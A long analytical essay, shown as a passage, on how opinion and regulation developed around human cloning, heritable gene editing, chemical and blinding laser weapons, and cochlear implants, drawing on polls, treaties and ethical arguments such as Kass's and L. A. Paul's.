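To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. The resulting embryo has almost exactly that animal's genes. In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Scotland announced that they had cloned a lamb, Dolly, from an udder cell of an adult sheep.

By then people had been discussing human cloning for thirty years. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in 1966 about the eugenic advantages of copying gifted people. When he returned to the subject in 1967, Leon Kass wrote to the *Washington Post* to object.

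Governments still reacted quickly to Dolly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cloning* records that President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission for a review within hours of the news. Eight days later, he banned federal spending on human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily (Clinton 1997, *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*). As far as he knew, the government wasn't funding any human cloning at the time.

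In *Recommendations of the Commission*, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997) agreed that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time" because it was not safe. It left the other moral objections for further debate, and called it an open question whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently. It therefore recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to revisit the issue.

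Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, went further than his commission by saying that cloning could threaten family bonds and turn children into objects, concerns that would remain however safe it became. His bill still kept the five-year review. An unsigned note in the White House Domestic Policy Council's *Cloning* file lists the review among the bill's strengths, because public views had already changed on artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. The writer evidently thought views on cloning might change too.

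California adopted a five-year moratorium on human cloning in October 1997 and made it permanent in 2002, but Congress never passed a ban. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but senators could not agree on whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. The same dispute prevented a United Nations treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration against human cloning, which passed by 84 votes to 34.

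### The argument from repugnance

Kass (1997) argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the best-known essay of the period, that people should trust their revulsion at human cloning. He accepted that revulsion is not an argument. But he thought nobody could fully explain what is wrong with eating human flesh, or with incest between a father and a consenting daughter, and that this gives us no reason to doubt our horror. In his view, the genetic risks of inbreeding leave most of what is wrong with incest unexplained. Kass claimed that repugnance in such cases expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He thought the same was true of cloning, and that people recoiled from it because they sensed that it violated something they rightly valued, not merely because it was new.

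Kass conceded that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, "though, one must add, not always for the better". Knowledge Problem's *Repugnance, Outrage, and Other Moral Excuses* recounts that the economist Bryan Caplan seized on this concession, which seems to undo Kass's argument. Marriage between Black and white people is an obvious example of such a change. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of it in 1958 and 94% in 2021. Many who disapproved in 1958 could have described their feelings in Kass's words.

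The example shows that repugnance can be badly wrong, which Kass had admitted. Eyesight can be wrong too, but we can check it, and Kass needs a similar way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice. Saying that repugnance is wise in "crucial cases" doesn't provide one. A reasonable test is whether the feeling survives once people know the facts and have met the people concerned. Disgust at interracial marriage mostly failed this test, while disgust at incest seems to pass it. The second part of the test can't yet be applied to cloning, because there are no human clones to meet.

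In *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning*, May (2016) gave 226 Americans a short explanation of cloning and asked how they felt about it. Only 11.5% mentioned disgust or something like it unprompted. When given a list, 31% picked disgust, 45% anxiety, and 68% interest or curiosity. May argues that an appeal to repugnance is supposed to persuade people who are undecided, and it can't do that if they don't feel any. Kass might say that films and jokes had already dulled the feeling, as he feared they would, but then he could no longer appeal to it as something people share.

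May's respondents were also fairly tolerant of cloning, which 47% thought immoral and 37% did not. May suggests that the explanation had dispelled some myths, such as the idea that clones would be mindless drones kept for their organs. This is plausible, but the respondents were paid volunteers from an online work site, and they could register doubt on a seven-point scale, so the results are only loosely comparable with those of ordinary polls.

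### Nearly thirty years of polls

Soon after the news about Dolly, 88% of Americans said that human cloning would be morally wrong, according to Gallup. Since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans almost every May whether various practices are morally acceptable. The table gives the percentages who said yes. The first two columns come from Gallup (2023), and the last from Gallup (2026) and Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

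| Practice | 2001 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 59 | 76 | 74 |
| Sex between an unmarried man and woman | 53 | 69 | 65 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40 | 67 | 62 |
| Research on stem cells from human embryos | 52 (2002) | 66 | 59 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 45 (2002) | 65 | 58 |
| Cloning animals | 31 | 40 | 27 |
| Cloning humans | 7 | 16 | 9 |

In Gallup's polls, acceptance of human cloning was 7% in 2001, more than doubled by 2018, and then fell to 9% by 2026. The difference between the 2001 and 2026 figures is within sampling error. Democrats and Republicans have similar views on cloning, though they disagree about most of the other practices Gallup asks about.

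Kass expected people to get used to human cloning. He complained in 1997 that IVF, surrogacy and the sexual revolution had made it much harder to argue against cloning than it had been 25 years earlier. Americans have since become more tolerant of nearly everything he blamed, but not of cloning.

An unpopular practice can still become more accepted. Acceptance of polygamy in Gallup's polls also started at 7%, in 2003, and rose to 21% by 2025, although no new technology made polygamy easier or safer in those years. Part of the rise may come from a 2011 change in the question's wording.

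### What scientists can do

Animal cloning has become a business. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other. A Texas company clones dead pets for tens of thousands of dollars. In 2016 the polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won Argentina's most important tournament riding six clones of the same mare.

Despite this, public approval fell to a record low of 27% in 2026. The drop suggests that people don't always come to accept a technology once it works, although few people have any contact with cloned animals, so they have had little opportunity to get used to cloning.

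Cloning primates is harder. In January 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. They used cells from a monkey fetus and obtained six pregnancies in 21 surrogate mothers. When they used cells from adult monkeys, as anyone cloning a living adult would have to, they obtained 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates but only two live births, and both babies soon died.

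A low success rate alone didn't stop IVF. Robert Edwards lost about 200 embryos before one survived to birth, while Wilmut's team transferred only 29 cloned embryos to get Dolly. But most of Edwards's embryos died within days, whereas cloned animals often die late in pregnancy or shortly after birth, some with serious abnormalities. A doctor who tried cloning in women would have to expect stillbirths and newborn deaths.

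Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never produced evidence. In a Gallup poll a few days later, 86% of Americans said that cloning to produce a birth should be illegal.

### Why people still reject human cloning

Danger to the child is reason enough to condemn any attempt at human cloning today, but people probably have other reasons too. Nearly half of May's respondents thought cloning was immoral, even though his explanation of it did not mention any danger. Fear for the child also can't explain why 64% of Americans think cloning animals is wrong.

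Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone wants a clone. Kass listed the uses that defenders of cloning had proposed, such as replacing a dead child or copying a genius, and noted that most people wanted none of them. Nobody has as much at stake in cloning as people had in IVF or the pill. IVF gained supporters as soon as there were parents with babies to show, and millions of women had their own reasons to defend the pill.

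Most of the people who might want cloning also have good alternatives. A couple who can't produce eggs or sperm can use a donor's, or adopt. Doctors once hoped to treat patients with stem cells from cloned embryos, but since 2007 scientists have been able to make similar cells from skin cells, without an egg or an embryo. This removed one of the main reasons to get better at cloning human embryos.

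People may also simply mean what they say. In another poll in Gallup's collection, 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, while only 8% favoured cloning designed to produce a birth. So most people objected to using cloning to make a child, not to the technique itself. However, they give up nothing by rejecting something they can't have and don't want. By contrast, people disapprove of extramarital affairs even though affairs are feasible and tempting. Only 8% of Americans called them acceptable in 2025, about the same as in 2001. But an affair usually has an obvious victim, and it is hard to say who would be harmed by the creation of a healthy clone.

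These explanations reinforce one another. Because few people want clones, scientists have little reason to make cloning safe, and because it isn't safe, there are no cloned children whose parents could defend it. Polls can't separate these causes. If a safe method appeared, we would probably learn more about how strong people's convictions are from the first few families to use it than from another 25 years of surveys.

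### The first gene-edited children

Opinion on heritable gene editing is much less settled. Doctors already edit the genes of some patients, for example to treat sickle cell disease, but those patients do not pass the changes on to their children. If a scientist edits an embryo, the change can spread to every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm, and so to later generations.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The girls did not need the edit, because clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing his sperm. A third edited child was born the next year. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that He had forged ethics documents, convicted him of practising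 medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, but they disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 16 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on making edited babies. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public notice and held a wide debate. Other scientists thought strict regulation would work better. In May 2025 three organizations that represent researchers and companies in gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. They had a practical reason to want one, since another scandal over edited babies could damage confidence in treatments for patients.

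### Better tools and new companies

CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this sometimes destroys a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing on human embryos. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge disabled a gene to find out what it does in early development. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia made changes in newly fertilized eggs, including one to a gene that regulates cholesterol. Both teams found less risk of chromosome damage than with CRISPR-Cas9.

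Two serious faults remain. Some embryos were mosaics, meaning that only some of their cells had the intended change. A clinic that tested a few cells from such an embryo could wrongly conclude that the edit had worked in every cell. Both teams also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA.

Several companies want to take this further. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says that hundreds of millions of people have diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis, and that it would be unethical not to pursue the research if editing can be proven safe. She was once personally involved with He Jiankui but says he has no part in the company. Another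 firm, Preventive, is doing similar work in San Francisco.

Tie's figure greatly exaggerates the need for editing, because most couples who carry these diseases can have IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. Two of her investors, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, are an example. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. She passes the mutation to about half of her embryos, so the chance that all of them have it is 1 in 8 with three embryos and about 3% with five. The couple got one healthy embryo, but lost the pregnancy. Editing might give them more embryos to try, which would matter a lot to them, but it isn't their only way to have a healthy child. It would be the only way for the very few couples in which both partners have cystic fibrosis and want a child who is genetically theirs, because all of their embryos would have the disease.

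The companies still face legal barriers. About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial of it. Tie hopes to change that with data. The new Dutch law on embryo research could make it easier to study editing at fertilization, though not to use it in a pregnancy. R. Alta Charo, a law professor, fears that patients will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules.

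### Objections that a safe method would not answer

Mosaicism and unintended changes are technical problems, and objections based on them should lapse if scientists solve them. This has begun to happen for some people. Amander Clark, a UCLA biologist who was not involved in the new studies, told Hunt that six years ago she thought editing human embryos was a "non-starter", but that base editing had restored the possibility of using embryo editing to treat disease.

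Some of the risk can't be removed in advance. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, points out that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and child. Kass raised the same objection to IVF in 1971. Animal studies can reduce the risk of the first attempt, but some child will still have to be first, and any harm might appear only in that child's own children. Society accepted this kind of risk with IVF, though mostly after Edwards had already taken it.

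Zoloth also worries about justice, because rich parents might buy advantages for their children that poor parents can't afford. A safe method would make this worse, since more people would use it. Governments could respond by paying for editing or restricting it to serious diseases, so the objection applies only to some ways of introducing the technology.

Many critics expect companies to go beyond preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he doesn't think the startups are being honest and that he believes their real business is "baby improvement". Tie denies that this is Origin's business. Some supporters openly want such improvement. Undark describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where some participants were interested in engineering smarter and stronger people. Editing could in principle go much further than ranking embryos, which limits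 parents to genes they already have.

Kass's deepest objection to cloning was that it would let parents impose their will on "the very identity" of their children, who would be made rather than begotten. Making cloning safer could not answer this objection. As with ranking embryos, though, the objection is weaker when parents want to prevent a fatal disease. Zoloth herself says that editing to prevent Tay-Sachs, which kills children in their first years, might be defensible. People who think embryos deserve the same respect as persons also object that scientists would destroy many embryos while perfecting the method.

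Public approval seems to depend strongly on the purpose of gene editing. In a Pew Research Center survey in the spring of 2018, before He Jiankui's announcement, 72% of Americans said it would be appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, while 19% said the same about making a baby more intelligent. If editing became safe, its medical uses would start with much more public approval than reproductive cloning, which has never had a use that most people thought worthwhile.

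## Chemical and blinding laser weapons

Unlike human cloning, poison gas was a working technology that armies used on a huge scale in the First World War, yet most governments came to regard it as forbidden. Blinding lasers also worked, and in 1995 governments agreed to ban their use before armies had adopted them widely.

### From The Hague to Geneva

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Under the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and lapsed if any other country joined the war. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. An introduction to the *Hague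 Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* traces the ban's principle to older rules of war against poison and against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned projectiles designed solely to spread harmful gases, so releasing gas from cylinders arguably kept to its letter. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration clearly covered. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people, about 1% of the war's military deaths, and injured about a million more.

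After the war, American and British chemical companies wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, and opponents of gas warfare repeated their frightening predictions. Price and Tannenwald argue that this campaign backfired by putting a ban back on the agenda. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban instead. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Delegates found the new bans easier to accept because they seemed only to repeat what governments had promised in 1899.

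In the US Senate, David Reed objected that the protocol would force American soldiers to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour with gas and then disarmed. He had colonial wars in mind and used ugly language about the people Americans would be fighting, but his argument had some basis, since gas had killed a much smaller share of the soldiers it injured than shells had. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

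The protocol prohibited using gas but not owning it. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first.

### Taboo or fear of retaliation

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but none of them used it in battle on a large scale. Japan did use gas in battle in China, and Nazi Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its death camps.

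Richard Price, a political scientist, thinks the restraint can't be fully explained without a moral taboo. On his account, people came to regard gas as unfit for civilized war partly through a series of chance events, and each ban then became a reason for the next. The main rival explanation is deterrence, meaning that governments held back because they feared the enemy would use gas on them. Others add that gas had limited military value, since it depended on the wind and soldiers could wear masks.

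Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation played a part. They ask why it stopped armies from using gas but not from firebombing cities, which also invited retaliation. A defender of deterrence can answer that commanders expected to gain something from bombing, whereas gas would have slowed both armies without helping either. That seems to fit the war in Europe fairly well. In July 1944 Winston Churchill, who dismissed moral objections to gas, asked his military chiefs to consider using it against Germany. They advised against it on military grounds, including the risk of retaliation.

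Other wars are more useful for choosing between the explanations, because in many of them the side with gas faced an enemy that could not easily retaliate in kind.

| War | Side that had gas | Could the enemy readily reply with gas? | Large-scale use of lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1915–18 | Germany | Yes, within months | Yes |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan | No | Yes |
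| Western Europe, 1939–45 | Germany | Yes | No |
| Pacific, 1941–45 | United States | Hardly | No |
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | No | No |
| Iran, 1980s | Iraq | Hardly | Yes |
| Syria, 2013 | Assad's government | No | Yes |

In these cases, nobody since 1918 has used lethal gas on a large scale against an enemy that could readily retaliate in kind. Deterrence predicts this, but it does not explain American restraint in the Pacific and Korea. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. But President Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised in 1943 not to use it first, and American forces were also poorly prepared to use it.

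Armies had neglected gas between the wars partly because of the legal and moral opposition to it, so their lack of preparation isn't clear evidence for a purely military explanation. The norm may have had much of its effect before the fighting began. Low military value can't be the whole explanation either, because Italy and Iraq found gas useful against badly protected troops.

Price and Tannenwald explain these violations by an old distinction between civilized and uncivilized opponents. Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas in 1988 by telling Europeans that they lived on a "civilized continent". Both governments evidently felt they needed an excuse. But their victims had little or no gas to retaliate with, so the absence of a deterrent explains the use of gas in these two wars equally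 well. The best evidence for the taboo is the restraint of governments that did not have to fear retaliation in kind.

### Violations since the 1993 convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went beyond the Geneva Protocol by banning the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

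On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people, by some counts more than 1,400, in Ghouta, near Damascus. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observes that this attack moved the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties of the war had not. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September to avert air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy.

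In October 2013 Price argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, partly because both sides in the war denied using chemical weapons. In an interview in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he said similarly that earlier users' refusal to admit what they had done helped to mark the weapons as aberrant. Such denials are a real change from 1915, when Germany defended the cruelty of gas by comparing it with artillery. But if both abstaining from gas and lying about using it count as support for the taboo, hardly any conduct could count against it. A fair test should also include whether governments stopped using the weapons, and whether anyone punished those that didn't.

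By that test the record in Syria is poor. Assad's forces went on to use sarin and chlorine. *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 named people. By then OPCW investigators had identified the perpetrators in seven cases. The OPCW's main penalty for Syria was to suspend some of its rights in the organization, including its vote, in 2021.

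Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into sites they could not visit before. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July, and in August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs designed to carry chemicals. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* adds that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remain open.

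Ukraine says that Russia has used munitions containing tear gas and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from one trench, and that on 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a weapon. According to Western intelligence, Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainians into the open and then shoot them. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* quotes Russia's representative denying the charge and accusing Ukraine of using such chemicals.

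American forces also used tear gas to drive enemy fighters out of tunnels in Vietnam, and their government openly defended it. More kinds of chemical weapon are condemned now than then, but some governments are still willing to break the rule. Britain warned in November that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention, citing Russia and allegations from Sudan (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

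Courts have occasionally convicted people for chemical attacks. In 2010 Iraq executed Ali Hassan al-Majid after a court convicted him over the 1988 gas attack that killed thousands of Kurds at Halabja. More often, governments have condemned an attack and imposed sanctions without bringing anyone to trial. Repeated violations seem to have made the norm against chemical weapons less effective at restraining their use, but governments have not come to accept the weapons.

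### How a laser blinds

A laser beam stays narrow over long distances. If it enters the eye, the cornea and lens focus it onto the retina, the layer of cells that detects light. A pupil in the dark may be 7 millimetres wide, and the eye can focus the beam to a spot about 0.02 millimetres across. The light at that spot is about (7/0.02)², or 120,000, times as intense as at the pupil. Light this intense can destroy part of the retina before the person blinks, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Someone who loses the centre of the retina may keep some peripheral vision but be unable to read.

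Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, estimates that battlefield laser systems could permanently blind a person from several hundred metres or a kilometre away, and from several kilometres if the person was looking through binoculars or a gunsight, which collect more light. She also warns that a laser that only dazzles someone at one distance will blind them at a shorter one.

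### The Red Cross campaign

Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that governments declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments knew nothing about such weapons and thought they were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings between 1989 and 1991, whose participants included laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and lawyers. Some governments argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so the organization had doctors compare blindness with other war injuries. The argument also assumes that soldiers would use lasers instead of bullets, when they might well use both, since a blinded soldier is easy to shoot.

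In 1994 the Red Cross published a short brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover photograph showed soldiers blinded by gas. It drew on people's existing horror of chemical weapons to make an unfamiliar injury easy to imagine. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign.

Blinding lasers soon became harder to dismiss as science fiction. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in support of a ban. The United States had opposed a treaty but changed its position on 1 September, three weeks before negotiations opened in Vienna.

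### What governments agreed to

The Red Cross wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban on a particular kind of laser. The United States proposed to cover lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. The French delegates took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second use. The Red Cross insisted on removing the ambiguity, so the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This wording was much harder to evade than that of the 1899 ban on gas shells, which covered only shells whose *sole* object was to spread gas.

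Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It also forbids them to transfer such lasers to anyone and requires them to take feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers. It exempts incidental blinding by lasers that armies use legitimately, for example to measure distances or guide weapons. This exemption includes lasers directed at optical equipment, which may be a loophole, because a laser aimed at ordinary binoculars would blind the person holding them and leave the binoculars intact. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call this blinding incidental.

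Ten governments wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. She seems to overlook the 1899 declaration on gas shells, perhaps because it failed so badly.

### Compliance up to 2026

The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser while the Vienna conference was still meeting, and Norinco apparently withdrew its own. The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined it. Twenty years after the negotiations, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* claimed that armies had never produced or used blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch was urging governments to ban fully autonomous weapons on the same model, so it had a reason to present the laser ban as a complete success.

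The claim about production is probably too strong. The Washington Free Beacon quotes China's official military newspaper as saying that the country had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". The newspaper said they could also damage night-vision equipment, so it is not clear that all of them are meant to blind people. The protocol covers use and transfer, so using them to blind soldiers would break it, but owning them would not in itself do so.

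There have also been incidents outside war. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, and in 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some Filipino sailors with a laser. China denied both accusations. But by late 2026 there was apparently no confirmed case of an army deliberately and permanently blinding enemy soldiers with lasers.

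### An old value and a narrow rule

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They could already kill the soldiers they would have blinded, and they kept the lasers they cared about most. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare. Compliance is therefore weaker evidence of moral restraint than the American choice not to use gas in the Pacific, where it might have saved many American lives.

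The Red Cross also expected blinding lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle and to spread quickly, including to terrorists. Rich countries would soon have lost their advantage and faced the same weapons. The Vienna conference had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies already used widely, but it failed to agree on new landmine rules that autumn. Blinding lasers were easier to ban than landmines partly because few armies relied on them.

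Governments could also agree without adopting a new moral value. The laws of war had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, although many officials doubted that this rule really limited what armies could do to enemy soldiers. Experts disagreed about whether the rule already covered blinding lasers, but most wanted a specific treaty. Much of the work was then to find out what the lasers did to eyes, whether doctors could treat the injury, and how fast the weapons would spread. Negotiators used the answers to write a rule about one kind of weapon, without having to decide whether being blinded is worse than being killed.

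## Cochlear implants and choosing to become someone with different values

The campaign against blinding lasers assumed that losing a sense is a terrible injury, but many people who have been deaf since birth don't think of their deafness as an injury. They belong to a community with its own sign language and culture, and they capitalize "Deaf" to mark their membership. When surgeons began implanting devices that give deaf children some hearing, the community's main American organization tried to stop them.

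### What the implant does

In a cochlear implant, a microphone worn behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor selects and arranges it. A transmitter sends the signal to a receiver under the skin, which converts it into electric impulses, and a row of electrodes delivers these to the auditory nerve. Unlike a hearing aid, which makes sounds louder for a damaged ear, an implant bypasses the damaged part.

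NIDCD, the US government's research institute on deafness, says that a cochlear implant gives the user a representation of sound rather than normal hearing, and that learning to interpret it takes time and practice. People who lost their hearing as adults can match the new signals to sounds they remember, but someone deaf from birth has no such memories. A user can take off the outer part at any time and hear nothing, though the surgery may destroy whatever natural hearing was left.

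### Why Deaf people objected

The US Food and Drug Administration approved cochlear implants for adults in the mid-1980s and one for children aged 2 to 17 in June 1990. The dispute over implants is about their use in children. According to the National Deaf Life Museum's *Cochlear Implants*, deaf people have generally welcomed the device for those who lost their hearing later in life. The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to adults choosing an implant for themselves.

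The National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991) called the 1990 decision scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound. The manufacturer had reported on only 200 children, and the association saw no evidence that implants helped children who became deaf early to learn English or do better at school. Nobody had studied what their lives would be like as deaf adults. The government had formally consulted surgeons, hearing scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no deaf organizations.

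The association's deepest objection rested on its view that Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority. It argued that society should not biologically alter a child to move them into the majority, even if that would spare them some of the burdens of being in a minority.

The scientific objection was reasonable in 1991. Karen Kirk, a hearing researcher, recalled ten years later that the first implanted children had a very limited ability to understand speech by listening alone. Results have since improved a great deal. NIDCD cites studies in which children who received an implant before 18 months developed language about as fast as hearing children.

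Better results don't answer the argument about minorities, which never depended on the implant working badly. One weakness of the argument is that the burdens of belonging to an ethnic minority come mostly from how other people behave, whereas a deaf person would still miss a shouted warning in a society without prejudice. The association can reply that flashing alarms, captions and widespread signing would remove most of the disadvantage. That seems true of many of the practical burdens, but parents can't create such a society for their child.

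More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to NIDCD's *Quick Statistics About Hearing, Balance, & Dizziness*. Christiansen and Leigh (2004), in *Children with cochlear implants*, note that many of these parents have little experience or knowledge to rely on when they learn that their child is deaf. They also can't leave the choice to the child, because an implant helps most during the early years when children learn language, and much of the benefit is gone by the time the child is old enough to decide.

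### From opposition to conditions

In 2000 the association replaced its statement with a more conciliatory one, which appears in CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001). The new statement recognized parents' right to make an informed choice and expressed respect for those who chose implants. It described the implant as a tool, not a cure, since a child who has one is still deaf. It urged doctors to refer parents to experts in deafness, and encouraged parents to get to know successful deaf people and to keep signing with an implanted child. It also maintained that parents could reasonably decline an implant.

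The National Association of the Deaf had accepted cochlear implants more fully than the idea that deafness should be corrected. Its *Standing Our Ground* (May 2026) opposed using gene therapy to alter hearing status and compared the targeting of deaf traits to eugenics. The association's view that deafness is a form of human diversity has hardly changed since 1991.

### Uptake and the dispute over sign language

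By July 2022, surgeons had fitted more than a million cochlear implants worldwide. *Pediatric Cochlear Implantation Candidacy*, from the American association of ear, nose and throat surgeons (AAO-HNS), recommends that children with severe to profound deafness in both ears receive implants as soon as practicable, including infants between 6 and 12 months. Since 2020, US regulators have approved implants for children as young as 9 months.

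Most people who might benefit from a cochlear implant still don't have one. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* estimates that in 2019 no more than 20% of people with profound or complete hearing loss had an implant in most high-income countries, and 2.5% did worldwide. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* puts the share at about 50% of eligible American children and under 1% of candidates in low-income countries. These numbers are poor evidence about anyone's values, because cost and a shortage of trained staff deny many candidates the choice.

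Specialists now argue mainly about whether implanted children should also learn to sign. Some worry that signing will cause the parts of the brain that would process sound to adapt to vision instead, making speech harder to learn. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* quotes a review that finds this hypothesis too weakly supported to justify keeping children from a visual language.

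Studies disagree on whether signing helps children with implants learn spoken language. In 2017 Ann Geers and colleagues reported that over 70% of implanted children whose families did not sign reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those whose families signed for three years or more. But parents may keep signing because their child is struggling with speech. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* describes a comparison with the opposite result, in which 66 children taught in both sign and speech understood more spoken words than 81 taught in speech alone. That advantage appeared only in children who received their implants before age five.

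The case for signing as insurance is strong. Nobody can be sure in advance that an implant will give a particular child enough access to speech, and a child who misses the early years of language may never fully catch up. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* quotes an estimate that perhaps as many as 70% of deaf children are deprived of language. Hearing parents can learn to sign well enough to help, though only a minority choose to. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* cites a study in which deaf children of hearing parents had normal vocabularies in American Sign Language if they were exposed to it by six months of age.

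### A value that nobody can fill in beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the implant to raise a problem about choice in general. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she considers an adult who was born deaf and has built much of his life around the Deaf community. She argues that even though he can consent and nobody is pressing him, he can't choose in the way that decision theory recommends.

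On the standard account, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. To find it, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

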